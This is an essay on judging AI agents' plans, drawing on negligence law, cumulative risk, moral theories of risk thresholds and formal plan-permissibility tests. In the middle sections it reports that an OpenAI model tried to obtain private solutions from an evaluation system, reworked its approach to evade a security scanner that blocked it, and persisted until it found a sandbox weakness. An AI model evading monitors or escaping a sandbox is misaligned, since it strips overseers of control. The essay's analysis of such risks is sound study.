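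In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), a second case about the same fire, the owners of the burned ships brought different evidence, and the Privy Council found that a careful ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. This time the defendants were liable, because the leak would have been easy to stop and the engineer had no good reason to ignore the risk.

### The duty to find out

What an agent can foresee also changes over time. On Monday, the agent knows only of the general 5% risk that the backups will not copy. On Thursday, it receives an error message about the backup folder. Deleting the originals will now almost certainly destroy the backups, so the expected loss rises from £100 to about £2,000, and even the employee's £60 check is worth paying for. Carrying out the stated plan has become unreasonable, although the plan itself has not changed. An assessor who learns of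 the loss afterwards must work out what the agent knew at each point, without treating Thursday's message as available on Monday.

The standard for foreseeability has to include what the agent would have learned from a reasonable amount of checking, as well as what it already knew. Otherwise, an agent that deleted files without listing them would have a better excuse than one that read the list first.

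Jill's case shows how to work out how much investigation is reasonable. Suppose a laboratory test could identify the cure. With the test she can secure an outcome worth 100, and without it the best she can expect is 90, so the test is worth up to 10. She should order it if doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by 2, and prescribe drug A without testing if the reduction would be 15. The charity's agent should ask the manager which folders must stay before it deletes any, because asking takes a few minutes of her time and the answer is of little use afterwards.

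Developers have the same duty, but a larger one, because they can test an agent on thousands of tasks before anyone relies on it. Rane (2026) argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Whether a harm is foreseeable therefore depends largely on how diligently the agent's creators investigate, and Rane thinks those best able to investigate currently have the least incentive to do so.

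In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find may later count against them. In principle, courts can remove the advantage of not investigating by asking what a proper investigation would have found. But they would have to learn this mostly from the developer, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check the investigations in advance.

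### Consequences nobody can foresee

Even a thorough investigation leaves most of a plan's consequences unknown. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, small acts can change which people are later born, so their effects need not fade over time. Some of those effects may be so large that a tiny error in their probability could change which of two acts looks better. If what we ought to do depends on all the consequences, we seem to be clueless about what we ought to do.

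Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 by distinguishing two kinds of cluelessness. Picking up a pen with the left hand rather than the right might lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but we have just as much reason to think that using the right hand would. In such cases of "simple" cluelessness, she argues, we can treat the two possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. Lenman doubts that we have a principle strong enough to justify this. Greaves is more troubled by "complex" cluelessness, where we have different evidence on each side and no clear way to weigh it.

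Another reply is to judge rules instead of single acts, since the effects of a rule that people follow repeatedly may be easier to predict. This works well for short-term effects, because people can see how the rule performs and correct it. It is less clear how anyone would learn which rules have the best effects over centuries.

The objection is much weaker against a standard of foreseeable harm. The order in which the charity's agent deletes files may affect the distant future, but the assessor has no evidence that one order is more dangerous, and a reasonable person need not worry about it. The loss of the backups, by contrast, is near-term and easy to predict. Cluelessness matters more for larger decisions, such as which country the charity should expand into, where there may be evidence of long-term harm from either choice. An assessor can then say that she found no reason, based on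 foreseeable harm, to prefer one choice, but this is much weaker than finding that the plan is safe.

### Should AI agents have their own standard?

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, and it is unclear how to apply them to an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so these rules might let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that where the law requires an intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Those people remain responsible, and they cannot lower their duty of care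 by replacing a human worker with an AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why legal liability sometimes depends on a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the speaker understood he was frightening people, partly because a stricter rule might scare others out of lawful speech. An AI program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect, but its developers can be frightened and may withdraw useful products. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason, because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to others than strict liability does. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm even if they were careful.

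Presuming intention is cruder than asking whether care was taken, because it treats every foreseeable side effect as intended and so erases the distinction between Strategic Bomber and Terror Bomber. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) want courts to weigh several factors before treating an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. Their approach fits the behavioural tests of intention proposed by Ward's group better than a presumption does, but a court would need much more evidence about each agent.

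Asking about the care that people took has a different weakness, because the injured person has to prove what those people did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule to address this. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness. Deleting files right after an error message about copying them might qualify.

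Both approaches also assume that there is somebody to sue. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principal behind them, and thinks existing tort rules are flexible enough. But Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that sometimes no identifiable human bears responsibility for an agent. Objective standards don't help a victim who cannot find the person they apply to. This strengthens the case for designing agents to obey human laws, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. Such an agent would have to judge for itself, during a run, what reasonable care requires.

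A reasonable person may be a poor guide for that judgement, because agents and people find different things easy. The charity's agent can compare ten thousand copies with their originals in minutes, which no employee could do, so under the Hand formula it should check far more than an employee would. But an employee may have heard where the backups are after a month there, while the agent will often have to ask.

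## Harm and risk that arise only from the whole sequence

An agent can take reasonable care at every step and still carry out a plan that no careful person would approve. This can happen when steps that are harmless separately do harm together, as in the storage plan, or when tiny risks add up to a large one.

### Safe steps in an unsafe combination

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call harm by combination "safety drift" and define it formally. They write a run of T steps as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is a step and each o is the result that the agent observes. Safety drift occurs if two conditions hold:

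1. safe(a_t | context_t) = true for every t, meaning that each step is safe given its immediate context.
2. The run τ as a whole violates a safety requirement.

In one example, an agent reads an internal document that contains passwords and then sends an email. Employees read internal documents and send emails all day, but if this email passes the passwords to an outsider, the two steps together are a data leak. In a longer version, someone asks the agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent finds the customer records, reads some customers' emails, saves what it needs to a working file and sends the summary as instructed, but includes the raw customer data in the message.

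Whether a step counts as safe depends on how much the "immediate context" includes. A guardrail that receives only the proposal to send an email will probably let it pass. If it also receives the email's text and a list of what the agent has read, the last step no longer counts as safe, and the guardrail can stop the leak. Many harmful combinations, including the charity's deletion after a failed copy, are therefore hard to detect only because the check leaves out the earlier steps.

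Checking each proposed step together with the earlier ones does not always prevent harm. Suppose that on Monday the charity's agent tells the old provider to close the account on Friday night, reasonably expecting to finish copying the files by then. On Thursday the copying fails, and the agent reports the failure and stops. The files disappear on Friday because the agent never withdrew its notice, and a guardrail that checks proposed steps cannot catch a step that was never proposed.

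The second condition also requires a clear rule about what a run must not do, and such rules are hard to write. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules track the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A run counts as a violation when it combines sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action. The rules ignore the order of the steps. An agent that emailed a harmless report, read a password file and then permanently deleted a scratch file would apparently violate the rules, although nothing had leaked. The rules also ignore what a message contains. As Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, some agents may have removed the sensitive details before sending, so the reported number of violations may be too high.

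The agent in the email example could cause a leak without intending to. OpenAI observed more deliberate behaviour in its long-running model. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted private, successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them from the evaluation system. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then changed its approach to avoid detection by the scanner, and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with monitoring of whole trajectories.

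OpenAI describes individual incidents and gives no rate, so its account is evidence that this can happen but not of how often. The account also suggests that separate checks are weaker against a capable agent than against a careless one, because a careless agent produces a harmful combination only by accident, while a capable agent can work out what each check detects and arrange its steps to pass them all.

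### Acts that harm only as a set

Derek Parfit made a similar point about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, because he would have died anyway, but together they kill him.

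This causes trouble for a reviewer who looks for the harmful step by removing steps one at a time. Suppose the charity's agent sets up two clean-up jobs, each of which will delete the backups. If the reviewer removes either job, the other still deletes them, so neither seems to matter. She has to remove both to see that they cause the harm. Parfit kept innocent bystanders out of the set by counting only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For an agent's plan, this would be the smallest set of steps that the agent would have to change to prevent the harm. Here that set is the two clean-up jobs, not the file listing that came before them.

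The criminal law has faced a different version of the problem, where the elements of a crime occur at different times. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), four men planned to kill another man and make his death look like an accident. They struck him on the head in a hut and, believing he was dead, rolled him over a low cliff, where he died of exposure. The defence argued that these were two separate acts. The men intended to kill him when they struck him, but the blow did not cause his death, and leaving him at the cliff did cause his death, but by then they thought he was already dead and so did not intend to kill him. The Privy Council rejected this argument and upheld the murder convictions because the men had done everything as part of a single plan.

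A developer might defend the charity's agent by dividing up its actions in a similar way, arguing that marking the backups as unused destroyed nothing, and that the deletion only carried out a list the agent had made earlier, when it had no reason to expect a failed copy. Much the same answer applies, because the agent made the list in order to delete what was on it. But the Privy Council could rely on a plan that the men had made in advance. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result may have decided very little beforehand except its goal, and it is less clear how many of its steps can be judged together because they share that goal.

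### How small risks add up

A plan can also become dangerous simply because it is long. Let p be the probability that a single step causes a certain kind of harm, and assume that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one step makes no difference to the probability at any other. One step avoids the harm with probability 1 − p. Two steps both avoid it with probability (1 − p)², and n steps all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them causes the harm is therefore

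1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a particular harm, a run of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance of causing it, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance. To keep the risk of the longer run down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per step to about 0.001%, a hundredth of the original figure.

For any fixed p above zero, the total risk approaches 100% as the run gets longer. Dhodapkar and Pishori obtain a similar result from their more detailed model, in which every agent that runs unsupervised for ever eventually violates a safety requirement. They warn against reading too much into this, because real agents finish their tasks and stop. The relevant risk is the risk over the number of steps a task is likely to take.

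The formula also helps explain why persistence is a risk. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction. The long-running model spent an hour on one before it found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from posting its results publicly. The formula may underestimate the risk from such an agent, because an agent that learns from its failed attempts has a better chance each time. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, which is another reason to expect p to rise as a run goes on.

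It is also hard to know what p is. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines an owner who wants to know how risky it is to walk her pit bull, Faustus. National records might show one serious accident per million hours of dog walking, but that is an average over all dogs and owners. A conscientious owner will know many things about Faustus and herself that affect the risk but that she can't put into numbers. Burri concludes that moral principles should not depend on a precise risk for each person's particular act.

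An assessor has the same difficulty with an agent. A figure of 0.1% might come from thousands of test runs on other people's files, and she can't easily tell how the charity's unusual folders change it. She can still use the formula to see how quickly the risk grows as the plan gets longer, and test whether the plan would be acceptable if p were ten times higher. She should be suspicious of a total reported to the nearest percentage point.

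### When the risks are related

The steps of a real plan are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may make the same mistake at every step, while a random network fault may affect only one. The table shows how much this dependence matters when the average risk is 0.1% per step.

| How the risks are related | Chance of any harm in 100 steps | Chance of any harm in 1,000 steps |
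|---|---|---|
| Each step is independent | 9.5% | 63% |
| Either every step does harm or none does | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At most one step in a run can do harm | 10% | 100% |
| The agent misunderstands the task in 1 run in 100, and each step of that run then has a 10% risk | 1% | 1% |

The average number of harmful steps is the same in every row, 0.1 for the shorter run and 1 for the longer. The rows differ in how those steps are distributed among runs. If a mistake affects every step or none, one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the rest are safe. Whether this is better depends on the harm. The backups can be lost only once, so the charity would prefer a few runs with many mistakes to many runs with one mistake each. A hospital might prefer scattered errors in patients' records, which its staff could correct one by one, to a day on which every record was wrong.

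When the risks of different steps are related, an early mistake is also stronger evidence about later steps. In the last row of the table, an agent that has done harm once must have misunderstood the task, so its next step has a 10% risk of harm. An assessor who kept using the average of 0.1% would underestimate that risk by a factor of a hundred.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's data show strong dependence of this kind. They ran agents on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and rated the danger after each step. Among the runs they used to build their model, no agent went directly from a state they rated safe to a violation. From the "mild" state, where an agent has typically already read something sensitive, 13% of next steps led to a violation. The type of task also mattered. By the researchers' rules, all 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of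 90 runs on system administration. A single value of p for all these steps would be too high for most and far too low for the rest.

### A limit that two safe acts can break

A developer could respond to accumulating risk by setting a limit, such as prohibiting any step with more than a 5% chance of destroying a customer's data. Philosophers have found a serious difficulty with such limits while studying absolutist moral theories, which hold that certain kinds of act are wrong however much good they do.

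Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what an absolutist should do about an act that might turn out to be of a forbidden kind. An absolutist who rejects every act with any such risk can hardly do anything, since almost every act carries some. But if he rejects only acts that are certain to be of that kind, the prohibition will almost never apply. He therefore seems to need a limit on acceptable risk somewhere in between.

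Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that no such limit works. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their example. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe that you ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but that it is always wrong to kill one who does not know what he is doing. Suppose that each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent in this way, that these chances are independent, and that your limit is 5%. The argument then runs as follows:

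1. An act is impermissible if it carries more than a 5% risk of killing an innocent person. Below that limit, it is permissible if it does enough good.
2. Shooting the first skier carries a 3% risk and saves ten people, whether or not you shoot the second. It is therefore permissible either way.
3. Shooting the second skier is permissible either way for the same reason.
4. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, it is permissible to do both.
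5. The risk of killing at least one innocent person if you shoot both is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%.
6. By the first premise, it is impermissible to shoot both, which contradicts the fourth.

Huemer calls the fourth premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The premise would be false without the words "whether or not". In his example, a bomb disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but it will explode if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is permissible only if she doesn't cut the blue one, so the premise does not apply to her. It does apply to the skiers, since shooting one does not affect whether the other is innocent.

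Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a wrong that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, the same wrong with probability p counts with weight p × W, and enough good can outweigh it. Shooting both skiers then does twice as much good as shooting one and twice the expected wrong, so no contradiction arises. The Hand formula works in a similar way. But people often adopt fixed limits because they do not trust anyone, least of all the agent, to weigh the benefits honestly, and they still need an answer to the argument.

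### Limiting the total

Someone who wants to keep the limit could apply it to sequences as well as to single acts. You may then shoot either skier, but not both. Denying the fourth premise in this way seems sensible for two acts, and is probably what most people would want for the steps of one short plan.

Huemer objects that a limit on total risk goes badly wrong for long sequences. Suppose the limit is 5%, and courts convict a defendant only when the chance that he is innocent is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%, which is far stricter than any real court. After 1,026 independent trials at that level of risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person is over 5%, and the courts would have to stop. A limit on the total would therefore rule out criminal justice in any large society.

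It is also unclear whose acts belong in the total. If the total includes everyone's acts, a jury must demand stronger evidence because of what other juries decided earlier. If it includes only a person's own acts, jurors in the same trial must apply different standards of proof, depending on how often they have served.

Both difficulties are worse for AI agents. A developer may run ten thousand copies of the same model at once, and there is no obvious way to decide whether they count as one agent or ten thousand. If their risks are added into a single total, the charity's agent might have to leave a file alone because a copy working for a bank had already taken a risk.

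### Counting each person's risk separately

Another reply keeps the limit but applies it separately to each person at risk. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) attributes this reply to Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who hold that some prohibitions exist because of the claims that individual people have on us. On this view, each skier can object to a 3% risk of being killed while innocent, but no one bears the combined 5.9% risk, so no one can object to it. Shooting both is then permissible, as the fourth premise requires. The reply also explains why a society may have criminal courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people but impose only a small risk on each person.

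The reply fails when all the risks fall on one person. If two independent steps each carry a 3% risk of destroying the same customer's files, that customer faces a 5.9% risk and the contradiction returns. Huemer thinks such cases are less common than risks to different people, but they are very common for AI agents because an agent usually works through a long series of steps for one user.

A limit on the risk to each person has a worse problem when the risk is spread over many people, because it can allow a plan that is almost certain to kill someone. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier can also end it by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying that city, which would kill a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids him to shoot the man but allows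 him to destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%. Tenenbaum describes a driver whose car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each individual's risk is only about one in seven billion, but it would still be wrong for her to drive to the shops to buy running shoes.

An agent could free disk space each night by deleting the files of one randomly chosen customer out of 10,000. Each customer's risk on any night is 0.01%, but every night one customer loses all their files. Limiting each person's risk helps protect against plans that concentrate risk on one victim, but the assessor also needs to count how many victims there will be.

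### Judging each choice on its own

Tarsney defends limits differently, first using the idea of stochastic dominance to try to show that they need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2, even though the first ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

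Suppose you have a ticket for a big match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. Keeping a promise is better than anything else you could do, and breaking one is worse. If you made no promise, the match is better than painting. Let q be the probability that you promised. The probability of an outcome at least as good as going to the match without breaking a promise is q if you paint and 1 − q if you go to the match. The worst outcome of painting is that you paint needlessly, which is still better than breaking a promise, the worst outcome of going to the match. So painting dominates the match when q is at least 50%, and you ought to paint.

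Dominance gives a principled but very generous limit. In a criminal trial, it would not by itself rule out punishing a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum that other principles might make stricter. A limit of 5% would therefore need some other justification.

Tarsney answers the skiers case with a separate principle he calls Minimalism. The limit applies only to single choices, and whether a combination of choices is permissible depends only on whether each choice in it is. If you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, and the 5.9% is irrelevant. Tarsney argues that this suits theories with strict prohibitions because they already judge each choice by itself. Such theories normally forbid us to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later.

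The weakness lies in what counts as a single choice. Suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet, but could also shoot either one alone. Tarsney says you are still making two choices, because you could have shot only one. But if your only options are to shoot both or neither, you have just one choice, with a 5.9% risk, and it is impermissible. Whether you may kill both skiers depends on whether you could have killed only one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive. For an agent, this would mean that it may delete the same two folders if its software can delete them separately, but not if it can only delete them together.

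Tarsney extends the problem to a thousand acts, each of which saves ten people and carries an independent 1% risk of killing an innocent person. If each act is permissible, Minimalism permits all of them, although the chance that no innocent person dies is about 1 in 23,000. He then changes the case in steps, so that the person does all the acts at once, then by pressing a single button, and then through a single choice. He thinks an absolutist's least bad option is to object at the last step, when a thousand choices become one. In a footnote, he suggests counting choices by how many outcomes a person can control independently, and concedes that the problem of counting them may prove fatal.

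Minimalism removes the contradiction by treating the risk of the whole plan as irrelevant. Someone assessing a long plan can hardly accept that, because the reason to look at the whole plan was that approving every step might not be enough.

### Comparing options without a fixed limit

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem extends beyond the theories critics have examined. It affects every theory that judges an act by its own risks, without comparing it with the alternatives, and that meets the following conditions. Every act must be either permissible or impermissible. Some risks must be permissible, and some must be impermissible even though the wrong is not certain. The moral importance of one feature of an act must not depend on its other features. Finally, two descriptions that pick out the same acts in the same circumstances must receive the same verdict, a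 condition he calls Moral Equivalence.

No theory of this kind can meet all of these conditions. A theory that permits some risks and prohibits others needs a limit. Acts that are permissible one by one must also be permissible when described as a single course of action. But enough small risks will together exceed any limit, so the same course of action is both permissible and impermissible. Lee-Stronach notes that a theory could avoid this contradiction by treating one level of description as the correct one, as Minimalism does, but it would need a good reason for preferring that level.

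Lee-Stronach offers two alternatives that compare the available options. In the first, you choose the option that does best at respecting people, and consider other benefits only to break ties. This rule sets no fixed limit that a series of acts could exceed. Its drawback is severe, since he accepts that the slightest chance of doing right would outweigh any amount of good. If saving the twenty people counts only as a benefit, you may not shoot either skier while there is any chance that skier is innocent. An agent that applied this rule to other people's data would seldom delete anything.

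His second alternative caps how much good can count when it competes with a wrong. Suppose avoiding the wrong is worth 100 and benefits can never count for more than 90. No benefit can then justify a certain wrong, but a benefit worth 5 can justify a 3% risk of one, because avoiding that risk is worth only 3. This seems much closer to how sensible people think.

But the bound brings back the problem of division. Say an agent performs a hundred such acts, each putting a different person at risk. If each act has its own bound, every act passes, because its benefit of 5 exceeds its expected harm of 3. If one bound covers all hundred, their benefits count for at most 90 and their expected harm is 300, so the series fails. Lee-Stronach can avoid a contradiction by choosing one of these answers, since he holds that the value of doing good may depend on what accompanies it. But the assessor then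 has to know which acts belong together before she can judge any of them.

### Where one plan stops and the next begins

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible, and regards this as an advantage of his view. In his example, a man is not permitted to fire a six-chamber revolver at Mary even if he removes two of the six bullets, which leaves a 67% chance of shooting her. Firing six revolvers at her once each, with one bullet in each, would be no better, because the total risk is almost the same, about 66.5%.

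In a less violent case, a man brings his dog to work, where one unknown colleague has an allergy that is dangerous only if she is stuck in a small space with the dog. The risk is tiny while he uses the lift just to reach his desk. If he becomes the lift operator and rides in it all day with the dog, each trip is as safe as before, but the total risk is significant. For Tenenbaum, committing to a series is a different act from doing any one thing in it, so it may have a different moral status. This view fits the assessment of plans well, because a reviewer who approves a plan approves the series, but it doesn't settle where the series ends.

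Several boundaries for the sequence are possible, and an agent can easily move some of them. If the unit is a single command, an agent can delete ten thousand files with one command or with ten thousand. If the unit is a run, the agent can stop and start a new one. The user's goal is a better boundary, and is close to the one the Privy Council used in *Thabo Meli*, but a goal can be part of a larger goal. Cutting the storage bill, for example, may be part of reducing the charity's costs for the year.

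Whether steps are grouped into one plan or several should not change the verdict on them, because the grouping makes no difference to the people affected. The charity is harmed just as much by losing its backups whether the agent described its work as one plan or ten. A rule whose verdict depends on the grouping is also easy to exploit. Suppose the charity refuses any plan with more than a 5% risk of losing data, and the agent proposes ten tasks with an independent 1% risk each. The charity would refuse the tasks as a single plan, because their combined risk is 9.6%, but it would approve all ten if the agent submitted them separately.

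Dividing up the possible outcomes can hide a risk, just as dividing up the plan can. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticises rules that ignore any possibility below a certain probability, because what they ignore depends on how the possibilities are divided. A 4% risk of losing the files is worth attention, but a reviewer who lists it as forty separate faults, each with a 0.1% chance of causing the loss, might dismiss them all.

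Merging plans can be just as misleading. If an agent combines a project that saves the charity £10,000 with an unnecessary deletion that costs it £2,000, the combined plan still saves £8,000 and looks good. The reviewer should ask whether the whole plan is acceptable and whether removing any separable part would improve it. If she compares every combination of the available steps, including doing none of them, the best combination is the same however the agent has grouped them. She can rarely compare every combination, but she can do so for the few steps that carry most of the risk.

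Expected harm is easier to apply consistently than a limit on risk, because the expected losses of the parts always add up to the expected loss of the whole, even when the risks are related. A limit needs a unit, such as 5% per task or per year, and someone other than the agent must choose it before work begins. The right unit may also depend on who is deciding. The charity's manager can reasonably consider everything the agent will do to her files this year, whereas the agent's developer has to consider all of its customers. With a yearly limit of 5%, the manager could approve five tasks at 1% each but not a sixth, although the sixth would be no more dangerous than the others. Tarsney finds it implausible that a person could be forbidden to take a risk merely because she had used up her "moral risk budget" on earlier ones. Such a limit may be reasonable for the charity, since each task puts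 the same files at risk and the manager can save the allowance for the tasks that matter most.

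## Moral tests applied to a whole plan

Once someone has settled where a plan begins and ends, a computer can in principle judge it as a whole. In automated planning, programs called planners search for a series of actions that leads from a described situation to a goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) turns five ethical principles into exact tests for such plans. The tests apply to whole plans because a step that looks bad by itself can still be worth taking. A utilitarian who judged every step separately would have to reject any temporary loss, even one that made a much larger gain possible later.

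### The planning model

The model describes the world with a list of variables, each with a few possible values. A fact is a variable together with one of its values, such as "the backups are at the old provider", and a state gives a value to every variable. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true. Some effects depend on the circumstances. Deleting a folder leaves the charity with one copy if there is another elsewhere, and with none if there isn't.

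The model also includes outside events, which happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state to reach a state where the goal holds. If an outside event is due after the agent's last action, Lindner and colleagues add empty actions until the event has happened. In the earlier case, the agent never withdrew its notice to the old provider, so the account would close in the model and the files would be missing from the final state.

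Finally, the modeller has to give a number to every fact and to each of the agent's actions, negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's value need not match the values of its effects, so the modeller can rate lying as bad even when all its effects are good.

### The five tests

Write u for value and sₙ for the final state of the plan.

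- Deontological: u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan, so no step is bad in itself.
- Utilitarian: u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could have reached.
- Do no harm: every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had left out any selection of the plan's steps.
- Do no instrumental harm: no bad fact in the final state is a means to part of the goal.
- Double effect: the plan passes the deontological test and the test of instrumental harm, its goal includes at least one good fact and no bad one, and u(sₙ) > 0.

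If leaving out a step makes a later one impossible, the tester skips the later step too and continues with the rest of the plan.

The do-no-harm test compares a plan's outcome with that of the same plan minus some of its steps. This can give a different result from comparing the outcome with the starting state. Suppose an agent finds that a folder of donors' addresses is open to the public, makes it private, and later makes it public again. The donors are no worse off than at the start, but the plan fails the test because leaving out the last step would have kept their addresses private.

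The double effect test is also more lenient than the traditional principle, which requires a serious enough reason for the harm. The test only requires the good to exceed the bad, by any amount. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) had required the benefits to outweigh the harm "by a significant amount".

### What counts as a means

To tell instrumental harm from a side effect, a program needs a definition of a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed one based on the order of the steps. On their definition, fact A is a means to fact B if A is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action brings about B.

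Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that serves tea to Bob and Alice. The robot plans to announce tea, which makes both of them want some, then serve Bob, and then serve Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving Bob, and serving Alice comes later. The earlier definition therefore counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having tea, although it has nothing to do with her.

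Under their own counterfactual definition, a fact is a means to part of the goal if that part holds at the end of the plan but would not hold if the fact were removed from the effects of some of the actions. If the announcement had not made Bob want tea, the robot could not have served him, but Alice would still have got hers. Bob's wanting tea is therefore a means to his own tea but not to Alice's.

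The words "some of the actions" matter when a plan brings about the same fact more than once. Suppose the agent lights a room with both a lamp and a candle to make an object visible. Removing the light from only one of these actions changes nothing, because the other still lights the room, so the tester has to remove both. But removing every occurrence can also mislead. If an agent presses a light switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. The tester therefore has to try every combination of the actions that produce the fact.

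### Two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. They give each survivor a value of 1 and each death −1. They treat pulling the lever as neutral and give pushing the man a value of −1.

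| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Pass | Fail |
| Utilitarian | Pass | Pass |
| Do no harm | Fail | Fail |
| Do no instrumental harm | Pass | Fail |
| Double effect | Pass | Fail |

Both actions pass the utilitarian test because acting leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. Both fail the do-no-harm test because one man dies who would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. Only the push fails the test of instrumental harm. The five would survive even if the trolley did not kill the man on the side track, but the trolley would kill them if the push did not leave the big man dead on the track.

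A plan to do nothing has no steps to leave out, so it always passes the do-no-harm test, even when five people die. An assessor who relied on this test alone would never fault an agent for failing to prevent a loss.

A plan can also fail two tests for different reasons. Pushing the man fails the deontological test because the push itself is bad, and the do-no-harm test because he dies. A program can report these reasons to the user. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds such explanations, for example by identifying a lie as the reason a plan is impermissible. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm tests to explain a robot's principles.

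The verdict on pushing depends partly on how the modeller divides up the facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact, "dead on the track". Suppose a modeller used two instead, "on the track", which is neutral, and "dead", which is bad. Removing the death would leave a living man on the track, and in the model his body would still stop the trolley. His death would then not be a means, so the push would pass the test of instrumental harm. This is the closeness problem again, and the formal definition doesn't solve it, because the modeller still has to decide how close two effects must be to count as one fact.

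### The cost of checking

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard each test is for a computer in the worst case. The deontological test takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For this test, the time grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, because the program looks up each action's value once.

The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For this test, the proof is a bad fact and a selection of steps that the agent could have left out to avoid it. A program can check the proof by running the plan without those steps and seeing whether the bad fact is gone. A "yes" answer has no such shortcut in general, since any of the other selections might still avoid the harm. "Complete" means that the problem is at least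 as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

The number of selections doubles with each step added to a plan. A plan with five steps has 32, a plan with 20 has about a million, and a plan with 50 has about 1.1 quadrillion. Trying all of those at a million per second would take almost 36 years.

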